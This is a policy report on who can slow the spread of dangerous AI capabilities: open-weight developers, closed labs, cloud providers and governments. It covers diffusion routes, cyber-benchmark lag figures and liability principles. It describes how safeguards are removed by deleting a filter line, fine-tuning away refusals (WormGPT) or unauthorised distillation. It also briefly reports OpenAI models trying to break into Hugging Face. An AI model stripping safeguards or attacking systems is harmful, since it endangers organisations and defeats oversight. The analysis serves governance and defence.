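# Who should prevent dangerous AI capabilities from spreading: open-weight developers, closed labs, cloud providers and governments

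## What is capability diffusion, and who is in a position to slow it?

Capability diffusion is the spread of an artificial intelligence (AI) capability from the developer that first had it to other people and organisations. Most capabilities that spread are harmless or useful. The argument over slowing diffusion concerns the few that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems at scale or helping someone design a biological weapon. Four groups have some power over the spread: developers that publish their models for anyone to download, labs that keep their models on their own servers, cloud and hosting companies that rent out computers, and governments.

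In economic policy, "diffusion" also means the adoption of useful AI by firms, hospitals and schools, and governments mostly want more of it. The word appears in export policy too. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law-review article, cites an American framework of January 2025 for the "responsible diffusion" of advanced AI. Wide adoption has its own risks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of failures that cascade through financial markets full of AI agents. Those risks come from the number of systems in use rather than from a dangerous capability spreading to new users.

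Sharing a model file often spreads a capability both to people who will use it well and to people who will misuse it. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to the people who repair the software as to those who attack it, so any delay in its spread also hinders the repairers.

### What there is to copy

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. Amazon's Ergo model, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The weights are used with two pieces of code: the architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, and the inference code, which runs the model on a request. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues say in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that inference code is easy to write and that a chatbot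 can write it. Someone who has the weights, the architecture and the chips to run the model therefore has the model's capabilities.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished model costs vastly less. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

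An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to its servers through an API (application programming interface). The developer can log requests, refuse some and close accounts. Those checks and the refusals trained into the model are its safeguards. Whoever runs a downloaded model decides which safeguards to keep. Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

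Fine-tuning and distillation matter for the rest of this report. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. Seger and colleagues estimate that a graduate-level course in machine learning teaches enough to do it. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is a routine commercial practice. *The 10 most viewed publications of 2025*, a list of papers by Amazon scientists, describes the company's Nova Premier model as a "teacher for model distillation", which customers can use to make variants of other Nova models. Distillation is a leak only when the owner of the stronger model has not agreed to it.

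### Five routes out of one lab

Suppose a closed lab's newest model can read a widely used program's code, find an unreported flaw and write a working attack. For now, no one else has a model that can do this.

A capability spreads most directly when someone publishes the weights of a model that has it, either the lab that first built it or an open-weight developer that has caught up. Before release, the developer can test the model, try to train the capability out of it or withhold it, and a government can demand a say in the decision. Afterwards, a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face can remove the file and hosting companies can refuse to run it, but neither can reach the copies on private drives. Seger and colleagues write that release has no "undo" function. A developer that discovers a problem can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and attackers have good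 reason to keep using the original.

If the lab keeps its weights, a customer can still try to distil the flaw-finding ability through the API. The customer submits thousands of programs, saves the flaws and attacks that the model returns, and trains a weaker open-weight model on them. The lab is best placed to act here because it sees the requests and can limit them or cut the customer off, though it cannot get back answers the customer has already saved. Where a cloud company resells the model, that company may know the customer better than the lab does. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes an early demonstration from March 2023, when Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on text from OpenAI's models for under $600 and called the result Alpaca. They took it offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating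 it stayed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Alpaca shows that the method is cheap, but not that it can fully transfer a hard skill. Copying the flaw-finding ability would probably take many more examples and a stronger starting model.

Stealing the weights skips all that work. An employee, or a foreign intelligence service that has broken in, copies the file. The lab and the data centre operator can guard against this, and governments can set security standards, pass on warnings and prosecute. In 2023 Seger and colleagues put the usual file size at under 256 gigabytes, and even 1.1 trillion weights take up only about 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. The best-known case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights. Meta gave them to researchers who applied, and within a week, by CFG's account, users had posted them on several websites. Because nobody had to break in,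 the case shows how fast a file can spread once it is out but reveals little about how hard it is to steal. A thief may also have reasons to keep the file private. A state that wants the flaw-finding model for its own hackers gains nothing by sharing it, so the ability would reach one more actor rather than everyone, at least until someone leaked it again.

Independent rebuilding involves no copying from the lab at all. A team elsewhere reads the published research, rents chips and trains its own model until that model finds flaws too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out why this gets easier. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on compute, the processing power for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* that money buys, and the quality of the training methods determines what performance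 *p* those operations yield:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), and so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions rise over time, as chips get cheaper and methods improve. This has two consequences. A given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can pay for it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, Seger and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and $450,000 for an equally powerful model by September 2022. A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and tend to encounter each new dangerous ability first. This is the performance effect. In the equations, money is the main obstacle, but as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, training a large model also takes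 talented engineers, and a team with plenty of chips can fail.

The original lab can do little to prevent a rebuild except keep its methods secret. The cloud company that rents out the chips can ask who the customer is and what the job is for, and can stop a training run partway through. A government can require cloud companies to ask these questions, or restrict the sale of chips. Once the run has finished and the team has moved the weights elsewhere, the new model is as permanent as any other. The access effect also makes rebuilds harder for the cloud company to detect, because the training run it would have to notice gets smaller every year.

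The last route starts from a released model that is good at programming but refuses to write attacks. A modifier fine-tunes the refusals away, adds examples of successful attacks, then either republishes the file or runs it as a paid service. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, which cybercriminals built on the open model GPT-J and used for malware and phishing emails. If the modifier had fine-tuned a model through a closed lab's API, the lab could have inspected the training examples. With downloaded weights, only the modifier sees them, and the original developer can rely only on its licence. A sharing site can remove the modified file, and a hosting company can shut down the service. Shutting down the service doesn't eliminate the file, but it does some lasting good because users who lack the skill or chips to run the model themselves lose access to its capabilities.

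*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, says in its summary on dangerous capabilities that once they proliferate, "containment becomes infeasible". This is a judgement rather than a measurement. It seems right about stopping people from copying a model's files but too strong about stopping them from running it, because a very large model needs costly machines that most people have to rent. Nobel and colleagues observe that an open-weight model that runs only on a few proprietary clusters is still constrained by that closed hardware. After a release, much of the remaining power to slow misuse therefore passes from the developer to the hosts, who keep it only while the model is too big for an ordinary computer.

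### Where each group's reach ends

The routes involve three kinds of actor besides the main four: sites that distribute models, people who modify them, and companies that build applications on them.

| Actor | What it controls | Where its control ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight developers | Training, testing, the decision to publish, the licence | At the first download |
| Closed labs | Weights, customer accounts, safeguards, logs of requests | At answers already saved, stolen copies and rivals' own models |
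| Cloud and hosting companies | Rented chips and the models they serve to customers | At machines that belong to someone else |
| Governments | Law, export rules, powers to demand information | At the border, and at what officials can find out |
| Model-sharing sites | The public page from which people download | At copies on other sites and private drives |
| Modifiers | The changed version, until they publish it | At the first download of that version |
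| Application builders | Users, filters and logs of one product | At the edge of that product |

Governments are the only group in the table that holds none of the technology, so they act by making one of the others act. Application builders are easy to overlook, but a company that puts an open-weight model inside a security product may be the only party that sees what users ask for. Whether a group that can act also has a duty to act depends on cost and fairness as well as reach.

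### Openness comes in parts

People debating the roles of these groups tend to sort models into open and closed. Nobel and colleagues argue that this habit comes from open-source software, where nearly all the value is in the source code, and that it fits AI badly. They divide an AI system into eight components: compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the developer adds to each request), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Different companies control different components, and each can be more or less open. Meta, for example, publicly released the weights of its Llama models but not their training data or training code.

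The eight components differ greatly in how much they help a dangerous ability spread. The weights contain the ability. Training code and cleaned data mainly help someone who wants to rebuild the model, while a published system prompt gives an attacker very little. So the policymakers whom Nobel and colleagues criticise for looking only at weights are mostly right about this danger. The longer list is more useful for identifying who else has some control over the system after the weights are public.

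Developers can also use licences to restrict what people do with their models. Meta required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence for Llama, and it listed forbidden uses. The Llama 2 licence also barred people from training other language models on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek expressly allows distillation from its R1 model. Seger and colleagues doubt that licence restrictions restrain anyone dangerous, since breaches are hard to trace and criminals will not care about the terms. They are surely right about criminals, but a large hosting company has lawyers and something to lose, so it is likely to comply.

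Amazon's terms for Ergo show how this might work. Anyone may run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model without a licence fee, subject to an acceptable use policy. But The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that a company offering Ergo as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. The clause seems to have a commercial purpose, but it requires every host above that threshold to sign a contract with Amazon, which could include conditions about checking customers.

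### One company, several roles

Amazon also shows why the four groups are better understood as roles than as lists of companies. It became an open-weight developer with Ergo. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) says customers can run the model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. They can download the weights from Hugging Face or use the model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models in its cloud (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Bedrock also carries other developers' open-weight models, and eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* lists Mistral, OpenAI, Moonshot and Qwen among the suppliers.

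Amazon is also deeply involved with a closed lab, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Amazon resells Claude for a fee and also sells competing models. It has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and held 14.6% of the company when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, so it cannot direct release decisions as a voting owner would, but as a major supplier and reseller it has other ways to apply pressure.

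Amazon's interests conflict. As a shareholder, it gains when Anthropic's closed models stay ahead, but as a cloud company, it gains when customers rent its chips to run open ones. A rule for cloud companies and a rule for open-weight developers would both apply to Amazon. Unless the two were written together, Amazon could end up vetting a customer who wants to rent chips while letting the same customer download a trillion-parameter model without any check.

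## How fast do capabilities spread, and what does a delay buy?

Developers, hosts and governments can delay the spread of a capability, but they probably can't prevent it permanently. A delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare, so its value depends on how quickly other developers catch up and how long defenders need.

### The general lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index of model capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how many months earlier the best model in the world had scored no higher than the best open-weight model available that day. This lag averaged four months, compared with the three-month average Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

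The figure depends on what counts as "no better". Index scores carry some error, so Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples, a generous standard. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, against 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up by the strict standard, but each score is uncertain by several points, so it could easily count as having caught up by the generous one.

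The lag also drops on the day a strong open-weight model appears, then grows by a day each day until a better one does. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. Two earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, were 71 and 130 days behind. These few releases show no steady trend.

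### The lag in hacking

A general index is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technically trained person with little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years of it. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both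 released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Together, the two kinds of test give AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months.

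The lag may be longer on the range partly because small differences in reliability, which hardly show on single tasks, compound over a long attack. If a model completes any given step with probability *p* and cannot go on after a failure, it completes all 32 steps with probability *p*³². At 98% per step it finishes about 52% of the time, at 95% about 19%, and at 90% about 3%. Real models can retry a failed step, which reduces the effect, but retrying well takes planning and keeping track of what has already failed. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they could not sustain a long job. It has only a few ranges, so it treats their results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks.

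Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, on any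 of the 41 flaws. The leading models achieved it on 20. The institutes called the results preliminary and did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 was behind.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In December 2026 AISI reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, a lag of about five months, and AISI judges that the gap "has broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the counts. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With ten attempts each, a difference of one success means very little.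 Neither model completed the hardest range, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, but anyone can now download a model that does about as well on these tests.

### What benchmark scores can hide

A model can score higher on well-known tests because its developer tuned it to them or because test questions slipped into its training data. CAISI looked for this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because strong models all score near the top of an easier test. But Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it well below the older Opus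 4.6 on a private programming test.

Jack Clark notices a similar brittleness in Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465* and suspects that Moonshot tuned it to benchmarks. Clark has a conflict of interest because he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. But Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and says this is one reason its four-month estimate may be too short.

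Distillation could produce the same pattern. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that, if this is true, the copied answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block hacking requests. This explanation is a guess that depends on the allegation being true. If it is right, closed labs would benefit, because their safeguards against misuse would also protect against copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that any such protection lasts for months at most.

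Other errors can make the measured lag too long or too short. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better with them. In all these measurements, the lag begins when a closed model becomes public. If a lab holds a model back for three months first, its real lead is three months longer, and defenders who get early access can use that time.

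### Why the cost keeps falling

The access effect, by which a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year, comes from two trends. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If the first model costs *C*₀ to train, then matching it *t* months later costs

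*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/24) × 2^(−*t*/9).

At those rates, the cost halves about every six and a half months. Over four years it falls about 160-fold, close to the 200-fold fall in the cost of training an image classifier between 2017 and 2021.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million, the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost, on the first model that can find and exploit software flaws.

| Another developer's training budget | Months until it can afford a model with the same ability |
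| --- | --- |
| $10 million | 22 |
| $1 million | 43 |
| $100,000 | 65 |

Meanwhile, the performance effect helps the first lab. By month 22, its $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the lab has probably reached some newer ability. Pilz and colleagues note an exception for skills with a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves the results and the followers catch up.

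The formula implies that followers catch up much more slowly than Epoch and AISI measured. According to the table, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be almost two years behind. Yet Kimi K2.5, which Epoch's data suggest used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Over that period, progress at the image-recognition rate would have cut the compute needed by only about a third. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, methods for language models may be improving faster than those for images, and tuning to benchmarks may have inflated Kimi's score. Copying, through distillation or published research, is another plausible part of the explanation. If it is a large part, a lab that stopped the copying could lengthen the lag, but only up to the time an independent rebuild takes.

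Anyone who downloads published weights pays only to run the model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 at list prices with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress.

### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous capability requires less computing power every year, a ban on it has to cover more people every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asks the reader to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable current models, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as enough skill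 to help a novice hack a power grid. A government can follow the frontier by watching a small number of huge computing clusters. But for a fixed capability, Toner writes, it is often only a couple of years before a high-end gaming chip can do what once took a world-class cluster.

Toner's alternative is to treat the time before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", during which society prepares for attacks it can already foresee. The buffer begins when people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it:

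buffer = warning before the first model + lag until the capability is widely available.

A government can work on either term. Toner opposes trying to deny access indefinitely but supports modest delays, and considers it valuable that the most capable models have stayed private, with open equivalents following months or years later.

It is unclear how much warning defenders can expect. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, describes recent gains as in line with long-term trends. It cites a largely accurate prediction from early 2025 that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. But AISI says two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Both accounts can be true, because a trend line predicts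 an average score fairly well, but a power company needs to know when a model will first be able to carry out a complete attack, and that ability can appear suddenly.

Four to seven months is enough time to write a software patch. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Getting everyone to install the patch is much harder. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, and two months later the worm disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the fix. Equipment that nobody can update without shutting down a factory or a waterworks takes even longer to patch.

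Four to seven months is also too short to develop a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first vaccine to pass a full-scale trial won authorisation that December, after an emergency effort on a scale with few precedents. Defenders preparing for a deliberate attack don't know which pathogen they will face, as Covid vaccine developers did, so the useful preparations are those that work against many. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antivirals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these take years to build. It is also unclear whether the lag in biology is close to four to seven months, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests.

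### Do defenders gain more than attackers from wide access?

People who favour open release often argue that it helps defenders more than attackers. This argument has considerable merit in cybersecurity, because a patch permanently closes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Pilz and colleagues add that developers with the most advanced models could use those models to find flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Open weights also suit defenders because, as AISI points out, an organisation can run the model without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't later change or withdraw it. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off.

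But the argument from stronger models assumes a lag during which defenders have the better model. If everyone gets the same model at the same time, defenders have to find each flaw, fix it and persuade thousands of organisations to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed it. The argument is much stronger when defenders get access first. Even then, the head start helps only the defenders who get it. A small firm that can't afford the best closed models, or whose requests a closed lab refuses, may have no comparable defence until an open-weight model is available.

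In the December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. They do suggest that it could break into small, poorly defended organisations, which are also the slowest to patch. Martin cites a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed ones in 2027. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes that regulators evaluate and control specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models, alongside support for defensive AI. This seems sensible for hacking, since most of what an open-weight model does has nothing to do with writing attacks, though the same skill is also used to repair software.

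The claim is much weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Any cure would still have to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. Wide access also helps defenders less, because comparatively few organisations develop vaccines, and a lab can give them access without publishing anything. Attackers face physical obstacles too, since they need materials, equipment and practical skill. This is a reason to check DNA orders and laboratory supplies, because those checks work whichever model the attacker used.

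Cost is less of a barrier to reproducing specialised biological tools than general models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, so a specialised biological tool might be cheap to reproduce from the start. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which people can already download, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards but does not show how much the model would actually help. Where a capability clearly favours attack, Pilz and colleagues want governments to develop ways to restrict it before it spreads.

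### Putting resilience first

Some researchers would rely mainly on preparation, with prevention as a supplement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how quickly people and organisations change than by progress in the models, which would leave institutions some time to reform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights have no such bottleneck, although the largest models still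 need scarce chips to run.

Resilience also doesn't depend on there being only a few companies whose models and platforms somebody can control, which Clark remarks is an assumption behind most thinking about AI policy. A hospital with a well-kept network is safer whether the attacker's model came from an open release, a theft or a secret training run, and it stays safer after the lag ends.

Slow organisational change also slows defence. If hospitals and water companies take years to adopt a useful AI tool, they will also take years to rebuild their networks, while a criminal group of five people can adopt new tools without a procurement process. Toner concedes much of this. Several threats could arrive at once if progress is very fast, a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models better at hacking, and critical infrastructure could prove extremely hard to overhaul. In any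 of these cases, extra months of lag would be valuable, and for an engineered pathogen they might help more than any preparation that could be finished in time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that adaptation is a crucial complement to limiting what models can do, which seems the better position. Each policy needs the other, because preparation takes time and a delay only postpones the harm if nobody uses it to prepare.

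However, withholding weights burdens the developer and would-be users, whereas resilience burdens hospitals, utilities, software companies and taxpayers, most of whom had no part in building or releasing the model. Toner finds it encouraging that so many people can start work on resilience without waiting for an international agreement. But a water company that has to replace its control systems because someone else released a model's weights might reasonably ask who will pay.

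## On what grounds can the duty to prevent be assigned?

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that programs well but refuses to write attacks. Someone downloads the file, fine-tunes the model to stop refusing, rents a server from a cloud company and uses the model to break into a water company that has not installed a recent patch. The attacker is to blame, but the police may never identify them, or may find them in a country that does not extradite, so the threat of punishment will stop only some attacks. The dispute is over who else should have had a duty to prevent this one: the developer, the site that distributed the file, the cloud company, the government or the water company itself.

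Writers on law and AI policy use at least five principles to answer this, and the principles give different answers.

### Five principles and one attack

Under the control principle, each party is responsible for the steps it can change. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) applies this to open-weight models, drawing on Buytaert's experience as the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code, while someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud. In the water company example, the developer controlled the training, the tests and the decision to publish. The cloud company controlled the server while the attacker rented it, and the attacker controlled most of the rest.

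This principle rules out pointless duties, such as a duty for developers to recall files from private drives. But a developer that publishes weights gives up control over their later use, so if responsibility ended with control, developers could escape it by publishing. Buytaert avoids this by holding the developer responsible for the decision to publish. That seems right, but control alone can't determine how much of the later harm the developer should have considered when deciding.

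In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed looking for the party that could avoid an accident most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar rule from the economist Steven Shavell: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. The cheapest precaution against this attack was probably installing the patch, so the duty would fall on the victim.

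The answer may change when there are many possible victims. Suppose 5,000 water companies each need $200,000 of work on their control systems, or $1 billion in total. Testing the model and withholding it might cost the developer a few million dollars, plus whatever legitimate users lose by not having it. Withholding the model may be cheaper, but it protects the water companies only until another developer publishes a comparable one, perhaps within months, while the repairs would keep protecting them after that. The least-cost avoider therefore depends on how long the protection has to last. These sums are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate because much of the cost of withholding a model falls on people who never got to use it.

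Courts tend to ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act and whether a reasonable person could have foreseen it. If an attacker could have used any of four downloadable models, the attack would probably have happened even if one developer had withheld its model, so each of the four could say its release made no difference. Accepting that excuse from all of them would be absurd, because the attacker would have had no such model to download if all four had held back.

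Foreseeability is harder to judge for general-purpose models. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), developers and deployers of a system built for one task can know or at least foresee the possible harms, whereas developers of general-purpose models design them for other people to customise and reuse. But the developer in the example only had to foresee that someone would remove the refusals, as people have done with earlier models, not that someone would attack this water company. The cloud company can more plausibly say it didn't foresee the harm, because renting a server is ordinary.

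*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when someone downstream removes the safety guardrails from a model they use through an API, the developer should be less liable and deployers or users more liable. The argument applies less well to downloaded weights. A lab that runs an API can make its guardrails hard to remove and can watch for attempts, so it has usually done something to prevent their removal. A developer that publishes weights lets anyone remove the guardrails in private.

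Under the benefit principle, those who gain from an activity must pay for the harm it does. The cloud company earned rent from the attacker. The developer may have earned nothing from the download, though free models can bring it customers and a reputation. Chipmakers gain when people run more models, and many honest users gain a capable model for free. The principle is more useful for deciding who should pay than who should act. A chipmaker can't see what an attacker asks a model to do, but it could help pay for the water company's new control systems, as could taxpayers who benefit from cheap AI.

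Under the capacity principle, the duty falls on those with the skill and money to carry it out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that providers of general-purpose models usually have more expertise and resources than the companies that build on those models, while the companies know more about how people will use the product. Taken literally, the principle extends to bystanders. A closed lab with a better model could have found the flaw in the water company's software first, although it had no part in the attack. The principle also places little duty on a small developer, even if its model is just as dangerous as a large developer's.

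The table shows how strong a case each principle makes against each party other than the attacker.

| Party | Control | Lowest cost | Cause and foreseeability | Benefit | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Strong until release | Strong if many are at risk and no similar model is coming | Strong, unless similar models were already out | Indirect | Varies with size |
| Sharing site | Its own copy only | Cheap to act, easy to evade | Weak | Some traffic | Moderate |
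| Cloud company | Strong while the server runs | Depends on how visible the misuse is | Weak without warning signs | Direct | Strong |
| Government | Only through others | Depends on the rule | Weak | Indirect | Strong |
| Water company | Its own network | Strong for a single attack | It left a known flaw open | None from the attack | Often weak |

The principles conflict most over the water company. If cost were the only test, the company might have to do most of the prevention, even though it gained nothing from the attack and may have no security staff. The principles also conflict over the cloud company, which had money, skill and control of the server, but perhaps no reason to suspect its customer.

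Separating the question of who should act from the question of who should pay removes some of this conflict. A duty to act makes sense only for a party that controls something useful for prevention, and cost and capacity are reasonable ways to choose among such parties. Benefit is a better guide to dividing the expense. Cause matters most after an attack, when somebody has to compensate the victim. The conflict between the developer and the cloud company remains, because each controlled a step at which it might have stopped the attack.

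### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a result, each can truthfully say that they did only a small part, and nobody answers for the whole. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. AI supply chains have the same problem, partly because different actors know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how people will use them. Deployers, often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models for the settings where the harm occurs. No single actor has a complete picture or controls the whole chain.

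After a harm occurs, the victim has to prove who caused how much of it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a chain in which one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user then causes harm. Existing legal doctrine makes it difficult to prove each company's share. The paper suggests borrowing from American law on toxic-waste clean-up, which it describes as making each contributor liable for its share and putting the burden on the contributor to show otherwise. This would help a victim, such as a water company, that has no access to the developer's records, but it would not help much if an anonymous criminal did the fine-tuning.

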